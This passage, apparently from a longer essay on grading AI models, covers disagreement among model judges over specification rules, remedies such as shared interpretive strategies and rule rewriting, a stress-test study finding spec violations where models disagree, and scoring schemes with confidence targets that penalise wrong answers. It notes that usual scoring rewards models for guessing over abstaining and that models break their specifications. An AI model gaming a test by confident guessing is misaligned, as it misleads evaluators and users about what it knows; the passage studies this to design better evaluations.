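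They tried two remedies. The first was to give all the judges the same interpretive strategy, such as reading the rule narrowly or according to its purpose. They tested 12 strategies, modelled on those courts use, on 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy. But for the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few of the strategies helped.

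Allowing fewer strategies can also increase disagreement, although He et al. argue that it can't. If three strategies say "complies" and one says "violates", removing two of the "complies" strategies leaves an even split. Even when a shared strategy makes judges consistent, their reading may be wrong. Telling every grader to read "abandoned" narrowly is like telling the assistant to "call it 18 months". It may be a good rule, but somebody with authority over the files should choose it.

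The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One of the five judge models assessed cases under each of the 12 strategies, and a program revised the wording to make the model's verdicts agree more often. He and colleagues report that this also significantly improved consistency. Rewriting the rule resembles a legislature amending a statute after courts disagree about it. An advantage is that anyone can read the new wording and object to it.

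Disagreement between the models that follow a rule can also reveal gaps in it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested 12 leading models on over 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between values. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often. Some of this is expected, because if a rule settles a case and models give opposite answers, at least one of them breaks it. But the researchers also found contradictions between principles and wording that models could interpret in several ways. They recommend revising the specifications where models disagree most. Penalizing models in those cases before anyone clarifies the rule would train them on whichever reading the graders preferred.

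### Scoring answers and abstentions

The same problem arises when graders score what a model says. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that under this scoring, any answer with some chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining. If an answer has only a 10 per cent chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

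*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a confidence target, the level of confidence a model should have before it answers. It recommends adding these targets to established tests, because those tests would still reward guessing even if a few new ones penalized errors. If each target is explicit, a single model can do best at all of them by answering only when its confidence exceeds the target.

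The size of the penalty follows from the expected score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k. With confidence p, answering is worth p − k(1 − p), which is above 0 when p is above k/(1 + k). To set the target at t, the penalty must therefore be t/(1 − t):

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
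| 0.9 | 9 |

The third row matches the folder without archiving, where a forbidden deletion loses three times what a permitted one gains.

Confidence targets assume that every question has a correct answer. Suppose a test question is whether the 11-month files are abandoned, and the answer key is the opinion of one grader picked at random from an evenly split panel. Either answer has a 0.5 chance of matching the key. Under the usual scoring, a model with this information should guess. With a target of 0.75, guessing has an expected score of 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1, so the model should answer "I don't know".

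That is better than a confident guess, but it would mislead an owner who doesn't know that the log is intact. She might look for a missing fact when the assistant needs a decision from her. A test could offer "unsettled" as a third answer, which would be correct when informed graders split and wrong when they agree. Whether they split is an ordinary fact, so the model can be more or less confident about it, and the same confidence target works. The test's designer would still have to decide whether one dissenter in five counts as a split.
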